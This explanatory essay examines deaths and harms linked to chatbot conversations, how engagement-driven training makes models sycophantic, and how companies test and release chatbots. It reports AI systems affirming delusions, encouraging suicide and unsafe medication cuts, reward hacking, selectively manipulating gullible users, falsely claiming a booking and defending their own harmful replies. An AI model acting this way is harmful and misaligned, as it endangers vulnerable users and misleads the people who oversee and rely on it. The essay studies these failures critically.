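**Delusions.** Some people come to believe something false and frightening, and the chatbot agrees with them. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself. Reporters who examined his conversations found that ChatGPT had affirmed his belief that she was trying to poison him. Jonathan Gavalas died by suicide that October, and his father alleges that Google's Gemini had convinced him that he was on a secret mission to free his sentient AI wife. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a survivor with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and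 encouraged him to attempt suicide.

Journalists often call this "AI psychosis". Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* objects that the media invented the label and that it has little basis in clinical research. The objection is reasonable, since the phrase suggests that the chatbot causes the illness, but the California man already had a diagnosis that can involve delusions.

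**Dangerous medical advice.** In these cases, the user may not want to die. A 31-year-old woman in Seattle died of an epileptic seizure in February 2026. Her ChatGPT logs reportedly show that she asked about lowering the dose of her medication because she felt it slowed her thinking, and that the chatbot encouraged her and drew up a plan lasting several weeks. Her parents have sued OpenAI. These cases may be easier to assess than the others because a doctor can judge whether the advice was wrong and what stopping the drug was likely to do.

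### Why lists of cases cannot give a rate

The most recent tally is of lawsuits rather than deaths. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted 13 new complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October 2026. State attorneys general filed eight, private individuals or their families filed four, and a mother filed one over the collection of children's data. Florida had already sued in June. Tech Justice Law, the organisation behind the four individual suits, had filed a dozen earlier ones with other lawyers.

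Few of the new complaints are about a specific death. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and cite suicides, violence, delusions and bad medical advice as examples. In one of the new cases that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced, the parents of 15-year-old Mathias Habib allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. The other cases concern harm to mental health.

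Lists of deaths are incomplete because a case is added only if somebody finds the conversations and tells a journalist or a lawyer. They miss people who deleted the app or whose relatives never unlocked the phone. They can also include people for whom the chatbot was incidental. Even basic facts can be unreliable. The AI Incident Database dates the Belgian case to 27 March 2023, though Claire never disclosed the date.

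A complete list of deaths after conversations with chatbots wouldn't give a rate. If 100 million people used a chatbot that had no effect on suicide, and 10 in every 100,000 of them died by suicide in a year, there would be 10,000 deaths, and many of the families would find recent conversations with the chatbot. There would be 11,000 deaths if the chatbot raised everyone's risk by a tenth, and 9,000 if it lowered the risk by a tenth. A list of a few dozen deaths could look the same in all three cases.

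Chatbots may also lower the risk of suicide. Miers and Yeh argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that chatbots help many people who are struggling but not in crisis. Incident reports don't include people who feel better after a conversation. Still, their argument doesn't show that the benefits outweigh the deaths. To find out, researchers would have to follow a large group of users and compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots.

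### What researchers have measured

Most studies so far have tested chatbots' answers instead of following users over time. Researchers at the American research institute RAND wrote 30 questions about suicide, and 13 clinical psychologists and psychiatrists rated them for risk, according to an interview in the Harvard Gazette (2025). The lowest-risk questions were requests for statistics, and the highest-risk ones were requests for information a person could use for self-harm. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude generally avoided answering the riskiest questions but were inconsistent on less extreme ones that could still lead to harm. The researchers did not test longer conversations, so they could not detect the deterioration that OpenAI has described.

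A study from Sentio, an organisation that trains therapists, looked at whole conversations. The researchers took seven known risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness and a previous attempt, and turned each into a statement. They arranged the statements in random order into five scripts, each for a fictional client. Forty-three therapists and trainees took part. As the clients disclosed more risk, the chatbot tended to withdraw from them.

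That is nearly the opposite of what La Libre found in Pierre's conversations, where the chatbot expressed attachment to him. Either pattern could leave a person in danger without help, but the two would need different remedies. The study used one model and no real patients, so it cannot show how common either pattern is or how it affects people.

OpenAI has more direct evidence, because it holds the logs. It estimates that more than a million people a week, about 0.15 per cent of its users, talk to ChatGPT about suicide, and that about 0.07 per cent, or hundreds of thousands of people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures come from the company's own analysis and count people in distress who use ChatGPT, without measuring how many are worse off for it. Ajmani et al. (2025), in a paper on the use of chatbots during mental health crises, say it remains unclear how common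 harmful outcomes are and how they come about.

### Causing, contributing and failing to prevent

People who say that a chatbot "killed" someone, and people who deny it, are often arguing about different claims.

| Claim | What it means | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot caused the death | Without the conversations, the person would still be alive | A clear turn for the worse that began with the conversations and has no better explanation |
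| It contributed | The conversations made the death more likely, or brought it forward, alongside other causes | Replies that strengthened a belief, a plan or the person's isolation |
| It failed to prevent the death | A better reply, or an alert to another person, could have saved them | Clear statements of intent, a poor response and help within reach |

Claire makes the causal claim that her husband would be alive if he had never talked to Eliza. She is convinced of it, and the psychiatrist he saw from time to time agrees. Both knew him, so their views carry some weight, but neither could observe what would have happened otherwise. The published messages give stronger support to the second claim, because they show the chatbot adding to a belief that ended in his sacrifice.

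Prior illness complicates every account of these deaths. If Raine had suicidal thoughts from the age of 11, ChatGPT did not start them. But he had lived with them for several years, so months of conversation could still have made them more dangerous. Pierre's earlier crisis is just as ambiguous, because he was vulnerable before he found Eliza but had come through that crisis without it. Pierre's growing use of Eliza and Raine's 300 chats a day could each have been a cause of his decline, a symptom of it or both.

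Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that outsiders should be wary of naming any cause, because even experts understand suicide poorly. It cites a review in which about half of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the week or month before their deaths. It also describes a psychiatrist who lost three patients to suicide in nearly 40 years. None of the three had told him they meant to harm themselves.

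This is a good reason to distrust confident accounts of a single cause, but a chatbot may still have influenced a death that nobody could predict. Doctors know that smoking causes lung cancer even though they can't say which smokers will develop it. Those psychiatrists also describe patients who hide what they intend. Pierre and Raine did not hide it from their chatbots, so a lack of warning can't explain the replies they received. Techdirt itself accepts that a chatbot could make things worse for someone already in crisis.

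A separate charge is that chatbots fail to prevent deaths. The clearest example is the case of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that she used ChatGPT mostly for recipes, job applications and puppy names, but had also given it a popular Reddit prompt that made it act as a therapist called Harry. Her parents were supporting her and had connected her with doctors, but did not know she was spending hours in these conversations, which they discovered five months after her death. The chatbot had told her to seek more help, but it had no way to alert anyone.

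Nothing in that account suggests that the chatbot encouraged her. A human therapist with the same knowledge might have called her family or a hospital. But she might have confided in ChatGPT because it could not call anyone, and if so, she might not have confided in a version that alerted others.

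## How training can make a chatbot encourage a user's harmful ideas

People in AI safety look to training to explain the replies that Pierre and Adam Raine received. They focus mainly on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so is untruthful or against the user's interest. A company can make a chatbot sycophantic without meaning to, by training it to get more of something that usually goes with good replies, such as a thumbs-up.

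### From a measurement to a habit

An operator can't directly measure whether a conversation did someone good, but it can count ratings, messages and return visits. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include Chai Research's co-founders Rialan and Beauchamp, describes how Chai did this. According to the paper, companies often want to raise retention, the share of new users who still use the app after a given number of days. But retention takes weeks to measure and doesn't show which of several hundred replies brought a person back. So engineers look for a quicker signal they can attach to a single reply, such as whether the user answered it.

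Developers use many replies labelled in this way to train a reward model. Like the model that predicts raters' preferences, it scores each possible reply, but its scores predict the signal. It can pick up any pattern in the data that helps it make this prediction, even one that nobody at the company has noticed. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them, the reward model gives such replies high scores.

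### The objective, with an example

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics of adjusting a chatbot to score higher. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) For a given conversation, training looks for the chatbot that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

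- $x$ is the conversation so far, and $y$ is a possible next reply.
- $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives that reply, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the trained chatbot gives it.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for the reply. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the replies the trained chatbot gives, so the first term is the chatbot's average score.
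- $\mathrm{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over the chatbot's replies, of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)$, and it is zero if nothing has changed.
- $\beta$ is the price of moving. A large $\beta$ keeps the chatbot close to the starting model, while a small one lets it chase the score. (Shapira and colleagues write the formula with the inverse of $\beta$, so in their paper a large value means more pressure.)

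Training multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a user writes that nobody can help him. The starting model is equally likely to agree with him or to urge him to talk to someone outside the chat. The reward model scores the agreeing reply 0.8 and the other 0.5. After training, the agreeing reply is $e^{0.3/\beta}$ times as likely as the other.

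| β | How many times as likely | Agreeing reply | Reply urging outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 57% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 2.72 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 20.1 | 95% | 5% |

A chatbot that always agreed would have the highest average score, 0.8. At β = 1, its penalty would be 0.69, far more than the extra score it gains, so the best chatbot agrees only slightly more often than before. At β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.07, so the best chatbot agrees almost every time.

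The reward model in this example rates the better reply only slightly lower than the one that agrees with the user, but strong training turns that modest preference into a near-certainty. Training can also make rare replies common. If the starting model agreed only 1 per cent of the time, testers would hardly ever see it agree, but training at β = 0.1 would raise the rate to about 17 per cent.

Reward models sometimes score agreement with a user's mistake higher than a correction. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They generated 64 replies to each question that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers selected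 more strongly for high scores, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. So training on preferences can increase or reduce flattery, and on most of these questions it pushed towards the truth. But raters can check the answers to factual questions, so the result may not carry over to conversations with a despairing person, where they can't look up whether the situation is hopeless.

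### What Chai rewarded

Chai's engineers had the chatbot write four candidate replies to each message and sent the user the one that the reward model scored highest, without retraining the chatbot. This can shift behaviour about as much as retraining. If each candidate has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing with the user and the reward model always scores agreement higher, the user gets a disagreeing reply only when all four candidates disagree, which happens about 6 per cent of the time.

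The chatbot was GPT-J, which Chai had trained further on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data made it bland. For the reward model, Irvine and colleagues tried three kinds of label:

- Conversation length: a reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send at least a set number of further messages (two worked best).
- Retries: a reply counted as bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one.
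- Stars: the app asked users to rate about one reply in twenty, from one star to four.

The length label can penalize good advice. Suppose a chatbot tells a man at two in the morning to wake his wife and talk to her, and he does. The conversation ends there, so the reply enters the training data as a failure, while a reply that kept him typing until four would count as a success.

Irvine and colleagues tested the chatbot on live users with and without the reward models. A reward model trained on 12 million examples to predict whether the conversation would continue lengthened conversations by about 50 per cent. In a separate 30-day test on new users, a reward model that predicted whether the user would continue without asking for a retry raised retention by about 30 per cent. In the same test, a reward model that predicted only retries raised retention by about 25 per cent, even though it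 lengthened conversations by under 4 per cent.

The paper is a rough draft, with the letter X still standing in for some of the results. Irvine and colleagues claim in the abstract that conversations became up to 70 per cent longer, but the largest gain they report in detail is 54 per cent, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. The central finding is still convincing because the comparisons involved thousands of real users and found effects in the same direction. But the finding is about engagement, and none of the paper's measures would show whether users were better or worse off. Irvine and colleagues also don't show what kinds of reply kept people talking, which could have been wittier stories or more devoted declarations of love.

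Meta trained a chatbot on a different signal and got almost the opposite habit. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that people can put on replies from the Meta AI chatbot. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them, and the increases were greatest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

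It also began saying goodbye for no reason. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so farewells scored well, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 per cent. Helpfulness scores fell by about 16 per cent, and safety scores fell too, partly because people seldom put a heart on a refusal. The goodbyes are a harmless example of reward hacking, and Han and colleagues don't report that the chatbot encouraged anyone to do anything dangerous. But they show how much a chatbot's behaviour depends on the choice of training signal, since Meta's hearts rewarded ending a conversation while Chai's labels penalised it.

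### Learning whom to encourage

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over several rounds. They used another language model to simulate the users who gave the ratings. In one setting, a user tells a chatbot therapist that he is tempted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs or turning violent, and gives a better rating if the chatbot supports the idea.

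Within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging such users. That is alarming but not very surprising, since every simulated user in that setting rewarded encouragement. Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the users susceptible and had the rest reward sound advice. The background text for the susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or over-dependent on the therapist. The chatbot learned to encourage that small group and to give nearly everyone else appropriate answers. According to the researchers, it could have learned to target these users without being told they were gullible, because other differences between the groups would have been enough.

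Standard tests can miss this behaviour. On benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the version trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored no worse than the original. Adding ordinary safety training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the encouragement, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using another AI model to screen the training conversations helped more, but it sometimes led the chatbot to use subtler tricks. In a flight-booking task with a broken booking tool, the chatbot trained this way stopped falsely claiming that it had booked the flight and instead began to talk the customer out of travelling.

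All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance that some would rate harmful encouragement highly. So the experiments show what training does if a few users give such ratings, but not whether real people do.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines real people's conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The researchers, from Anthropic and elsewhere, used software to rate 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, judgments or actions, for example by confirming that strangers were persecuting them. Severe distortion of beliefs was possible in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. Even a reward model that Anthropic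 had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the more distorting reply higher.

These results make Williams and colleagues' assumption only somewhat more plausible, because people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and approving a flattering answer about a love affair is very different from approving one that encourages self-harm. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may simply want to defer to a machine.

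### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update unintentionally made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. By 27 April, the company had noticed the problem and changed the model's hidden instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

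OpenAI's account closely fits the mechanism. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's earlier, shorter explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

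Shapira and colleagues suggest that this kind of feedback might be especially risky because ChatGPT users who click on a thumb are judging replies to their own messages, while paid raters usually judge replies to somebody else's. A user who is mistaken is therefore likely to prefer an answer that repeats his mistake. The researchers haven't tested this conjecture.

OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't catch the problem. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model checked for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update. But users' approval is weak evidence that a model isn't sycophantic, because people tend to like sycophantic models.

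### Sycophancy and delusion in the models of 2026

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on real conversations. Eighteen people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, for example by drawing them into delusions, gave the researchers their chat logs. Most of the logs were of conversations with GPT-4o. The researchers took 589 excerpts, typically about 20 messages long, and had a newer model write the next reply after each user message. Another AI model then checked the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or telling the user that his ideas were very important.

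| Model | Sycophantic behaviour | Delusional behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original replies in the logs | 62% | 86% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 21% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10% | 13% |

The original replies are a misleading baseline because the researchers picked these stretches of conversation for their bad replies. GPT-4o did much better when they ran it again. It is fairer to compare that second run with GPT-5.4, which reduced delusional behaviour from 50 to 16 per cent. But newer and larger models were not reliably better. GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI judge also agreed with human annotators only about 78 per cent of the time. Because the logs came from only 18 people, the percentages show how models compare on hard cases but not how often an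 ordinary user would get such a reply.

A low sycophancy score doesn't make a model safe either. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, had the lowest sycophancy of all, but it discouraged users from harming themselves or others in only 5 per cent of the replies the researchers checked for this. GPT-5.4 did so in 63 per cent.

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the training by subtracting a penalty from a reply's score whenever it endorses a user's false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops sycophancy from growing while changing the trained chatbot as little as possible. In the example above, a penalty of 0.3 would cancel the advantage of agreeing and make the two replies equally likely again. The difficulty is building a detector for harmful agreement. "That sounds exhausting" and "You're right, nothing will change" are both warm answers to a desperate message, but only the second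 endorses the despair. *FIGS (2026)* is a benchmark designed to measure sycophancy over several turns of conversation without penalising empathy.

### Misalignment or capability failure

A harmful reply could also come from a model that can't do better. To check, a tester can remove the pressure to agree by opening a new conversation with the same model, presenting the user's messages as a stranger's, and asking whether this person is at risk and what a friend should say. If the model identifies the danger there but encouraged the user in the original conversation, it had the ability and didn't use it, which points to misalignment. If it misses the danger both times, a capability failure is more likely.

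According to Shapira and colleagues, most studies of sycophancy ask a model a question neutrally and then again with the user's mistaken view attached. A model that gets the neutral version wrong isn't sycophantic on that question, because it had no correct answer to abandon.

Moore and colleagues found a case in which a large Qwen model wrote out its reasoning before replying to a user who believed that his chatbot had come alive. The model wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but then concluded that within the story it was alive through the user's love. Written reasoning isn't always a true record of how a model reaches its answer, but this example makes it unlikely that the model lacked the correct answer.

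The test can mislead if the tester asks the chatbot about a reply it has just written. Williams and colleagues found that their trained models, when asked about their harmful replies afterwards, reliably justified them as harmless. A tester who believed these answers might conclude that the model couldn't tell harmful replies from harmless ones, when training had taught it to justify harmful replies. This is a good reason to run the test in a fresh conversation, using a description of a stranger.

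However, a fresh conversation both removes the user's opinion and shortens the text the model has to handle. Length matters by itself. In one of Moore and colleagues' comparisons, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30 to 41 per cent. A model that does well in a fresh chat and badly after months of messages might be yielding to the user, or it might be handling long text poorly, which would be a capability failure. To find out which, a tester could keep the conversation the same length but replace the user's hopeless remarks with neutral ones.

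The test may be inconclusive for a weak model such as GPT-J. GPT-J continues text, and Chai had trained it further on fiction. Asked whether a stranger is in danger, it might answer wrongly because it is poor at answering any question, or correctly by luck. A better test for Chai's chatbot would look at the three candidates that the reward model rejected each time. If they often included a reply urging the user to get help, then GPT-J could produce good replies and the reward model was discarding them. The fault would then lie in what Chai rewarded, even if GPT-J did not understand the danger. The chatbot made a few attempts to cheer up De Standaard's reporters before it urged suicide, so it could produce such replies. Only Chai could check how often the reward model rejected them.

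### What this says about the individual deaths

These experiments show that training a chatbot on users' reactions can make it encourage harmful ideas, and that some released chatbots have been sycophantic. None of them examined the case of a person who died, so the claim that such training explains a particular conversation is an inference, and it is stronger in some cases than in others.

In Pierre's case, the link between engagement and the chatbot's behaviour rests partly on Rialan's remark that Chai had optimised the model to be engaging. The paper describes how Chai's engineers did this, but no public record shows whether a reward model chose the replies Pierre read, or what the alternatives were. A simpler explanation is that a model trained on fiction might have offered him a shared life in paradise without any reward for engagement, because lovers in novels often promise to be together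 after death.

Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the update that it later withdrew, so that update can't explain what ChatGPT told him. OpenAI says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before then, so the earlier version may have had a milder form of the same fault. If ChatGPT referred Raine to help as often as OpenAI claims in its court defence, it could often detect that he was in danger. Capability failure is then a less convincing explanation for the replies his parents quote, unless a separate filter triggered the referrals and the model itself failed to detect the danger.

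The case of the woman in Seattle who died of a seizure is the easiest to test. A tester could ask the same version of ChatGPT, in neutral words, whether a person with epilepsy can safely cut down this medication without a doctor. If it warned against this, even though it had drawn up a plan for a user who wanted one, sycophancy would be a strong explanation. If it got the neutral question wrong too, the problem was a factual error.

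## How a company decides to release a chatbot, and which rules apply

Training can make a chatbot likely to give harmful replies, but the public sees those replies only after a company releases the chatbot. People in AI ethics focus on the decision to release it and judge that decision by the company's duties to the public: care, honesty, consent, a fair distribution of risk, and accountability.

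### How Chai and OpenAI met these duties

A careful company looks for harm before its customers encounter it. The tests that Chai's engineers published measured how long people kept talking and whether they came back. Before launch, anyone at Chai could have run the test that the newspaper De Standaard ran, in which a character on the app urged suicide. Chai may have run safety tests that it never published, but if so, they missed this problem. After the Belgian death, the company told the media it was "working our hardest to minimise harm", according to Fraser, an Australian law lecturer who wrote about companion chatbots in 2024.

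According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company had long checked new models for bad replies about suicide and self-harm. It announced only in October 2025, six months after Adam Raine died, that it was adding emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests. It also published scores for how often two versions of GPT-5, the successor to the GPT-4o model that Raine had used, replied as OpenAI wanted in difficult test conversations.

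| Subject of the conversations | In the standard tests before October 2025? | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Yes | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | No | 50% | 97% |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | No | 27% | 92% |

The August version did worst on the two subjects that the standard tests had left out. OpenAI chose conversations that models tend to fail on and graded the responses with its own software, so the scores are weak evidence of how the model performs in ordinary chats. The three sets of conversations may also differ in difficulty. But the rapid improvement suggests that OpenAI could have fixed much of the problem earlier if it had measured it.

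Honesty concerns what a company tells people about the product. Chai's app gave no warning when users talked about suicide. OpenAI's terms of service forbade asking ChatGPT for advice about suicide, and the company now relies on that rule in court. But a teenager or parent who read the rule would not learn from it that the safeguards can weaken in a long conversation, as OpenAI has since acknowledged. The eight states that sued the company in October 2026 allege that it misled users about whether its safety testing was adequate, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

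Consent is harder when users are minors. McLaughlin (2026) reports in *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* that OpenAI intends ChatGPT for people aged 13 and over, and that those under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian. The company therefore expected teenagers to use it. In a Pew Research Center survey published in December 2025, 64 per cent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they used chatbots, and ChatGPT was by far the most popular. A parent who agrees to a child using ChatGPT for schoolwork hasn't agreed to months of conversation about suicide. OpenAI did not introduce a version for teenagers until August 2026.

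Pierre was an adult, so age checks at Chai would have made no difference to him. He could agree to talk to a fictional character, but he couldn't meaningfully accept a risk the company hadn't told him about.

The more human a chatbot seems, the harder it may be for a user to keep that risk in mind. People tend to attribute understanding and feeling to a program that talks with them, even when they know it is a program. This is called the ELIZA effect, after Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot. The character Pierre talked to was also named Eliza. Fraser argues that because of this tendency, labelling a chatbot as artificial isn't enough. He also points to the design of the product, since Character.AI's interface looks like an ordinary text conversation with a person. Chai deliberately made its chatbot more emotional. ChatGPT wasn't playing a character, but according to the Raines' complaint it still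 offered their son a place where "someone" would see him.

Longer use benefits the company and often the user, but the severe risk falls on a small number of people, who may be the least able to judge it. This problem of fair distribution is clearest at Chai, whose engineers selected replies to keep people talking. OpenAI's incentives are less direct, but The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* describes a company under intense pressure to grow quickly and turn users into paying customers.

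Neither Chai nor OpenAI had to justify its decision in advance. After Pierre's death, Chai's co-founder acknowledged that the company itself had done the emotional tuning. OpenAI attributes Raine's death partly to misuse, but a week after his parents sued, it published a 120-day plan that promised stronger protections for teenagers and an option to add trusted contacts, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes. The plan was voluntary, so OpenAI could decide what counted as fulfilling it.

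### How many users in distress a company should expect

OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder calculates that this is about 1.2 million people, based on roughly 800 million users a week. OpenAI gives the same share for people who seem unusually attached to the chatbot. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

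The estimate is rough because even a good detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 800,000 of the 800 million users are planning suicide and the detector finds 80 per cent of them, or 640,000 people. If it also wrongly flags 0.07 per cent of everyone else, it adds about 560,000 false alarms, for the same total of 1.2 million. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its method to a test for a rare disease. The detector also misses people who never write down what they intend.

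The exact figure hardly matters for a decision about release, because a tenth of the estimate would still be 120,000 people a week. If the same 0.15 per cent applied to Chai, and all five million of its users opened the app in a given week, 7,500 of them would show such signs. The share may well be higher for a companion app, because lonely people have more reason to want one.

OpenAI published its estimate after both deaths, but it had earlier warnings. When Raine began writing to ChatGPT about suicide in late autumn 2024, the Belgian case had been public for more than a year and a half, and Megan Garcia had just sued Character.AI. Chai had fewer warnings in early 2023, but a company that offers friendship to millions of people can expect some of them to be in despair.

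### Testing chatbots on people in crisis

A company could test how a chatbot would answer such people. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, a study led from Stanford University, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) drew 17 features of good care, such as not going along with delusions, from ten guidelines and manuals for therapists. They then wrote ten test messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessive or compulsive behaviour. For each message, they used a yes-or-no question to judge whether a reply was appropriate.

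The researchers sent the messages to GPT-4o and several of Meta's Llama models, both on their own and after long extracts from real therapy sessions. They also gave the models a summary of good practice to help them do well.

- Sixteen human therapists answered appropriately 93 per cent of the time, while every model scored below 80 per cent overall.
- Replies to suicidal messages were appropriate about 80 per cent of the time. For delusions, GPT-4o and the largest Llama model managed only about 45 per cent.
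- Five chatbots that the public could already use for therapy or support, including one on a dedicated therapy platform, averaged about 50 per cent.

In a separate experiment, the models read descriptions of fictional people and answered questions such as whether they would work closely with the person described. GPT-4o's answers showed stigma towards people with mental health conditions 38 per cent of the time, and the largest Llama model's 75 per cent.

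The study used only ten messages, and some did not follow naturally from the therapy sessions the researchers had placed before them. It also measured the models' replies, not their effects on readers. But the results may make the models look better than they would in ordinary use, because the summary of good practice improved their answers considerably and an ordinary user's chatbot would not have had it. The study appeared in April 2025, too late to influence the release of the version of ChatGPT that Raine used. OpenAI could still have run a similar test before that release, since it required little more than a psychiatrist and ten messages.

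### Does longer use make people dependent?

OpenAI had taken part in research on dependence before Raine died. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025) describes a study in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

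People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people, even after the researchers controlled for each person's starting levels. The link was strongest for emotional dependence (a regression coefficient of 0.10, against 0.03 for loneliness). This doesn't prove that longer use caused these outcomes, because the researchers assigned people a voice and a topic but not an amount of time. People whose lives were getting worse may have turned to the chatbot more.

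The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. It also provides little evidence about extreme use. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, whereas Raine's parents allege more than 300 chats a day.

The result for the engaging voice is harder to interpret. Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those who heard this voice were less dependent than those who typed, which counts against the idea that a more human chatbot always creates more dependence. But people who heard the voice used the chatbot for longer, averaging 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for those who typed. If the voice led people to stay longer, and staying longer increased dependence, comparing people who spent equal time with the chatbot leaves out part of the voice's effect.

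Chai could experiment on customers as part of its business. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, by contrast, an ethics board approved the design and participants gave explicit consent. Participants received $100, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

Research on companion chatbots shows that customer satisfaction is a poor guide to safety. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported both less loneliness and more problematic use. Such users would probably rate the product highly and keep using it. In another study it covers, users of Replika, a companion app, felt intense loss when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship. A company that releases a companion chatbot therefore also has to plan how to change or withdraw it without hurting the people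 who depend on it.

### The case for release

Keeping chatbots from the public could also do harm, because many people have no other support. According to Moore and colleagues, only 48 per cent of people in the United States who need mental health care receive it. They cite a survey of American chatbot users with diagnosed mental health conditions, in which almost half had used a chatbot for support. Of those, more than half found it helpful, while 9 per cent reported dismissive, incorrect or offensive replies. Some respondents to another survey, of more than a thousand Replika users, said the chatbot had helped them not to act on suicidal thoughts. Surveys of current users leave out anyone who died or stopped using the product, but these benefits deserve some weight.

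A randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot trained on therapeutic conversations, provides better evidence. Over four weeks, the chatbot reduced symptoms of several common conditions more than being on a waiting list did. The researchers excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, used a second model to detect crises, and had clinicians review every message. Moore and colleagues treat these precautions as a weakness of the evidence, because the chatbot wasn't working alone. The same precautions could equally serve as a model for a careful release. The trial can't support offering a chatbot to everyone without them, because it excluded the people at greatest risk.

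A second argument is that adults should be free to decide whom or what they talk to. Most people who chat with a fictional partner come to no harm, and many would resent a company that treated every mention of death as an emergency. This is a good argument against a ban, but a weaker defence of a chatbot that a company has tuned to keep people talking, because users can't take account of a pressure they don't know about. Someone in a severe crisis may also be less able to make the free choice the argument depends on.

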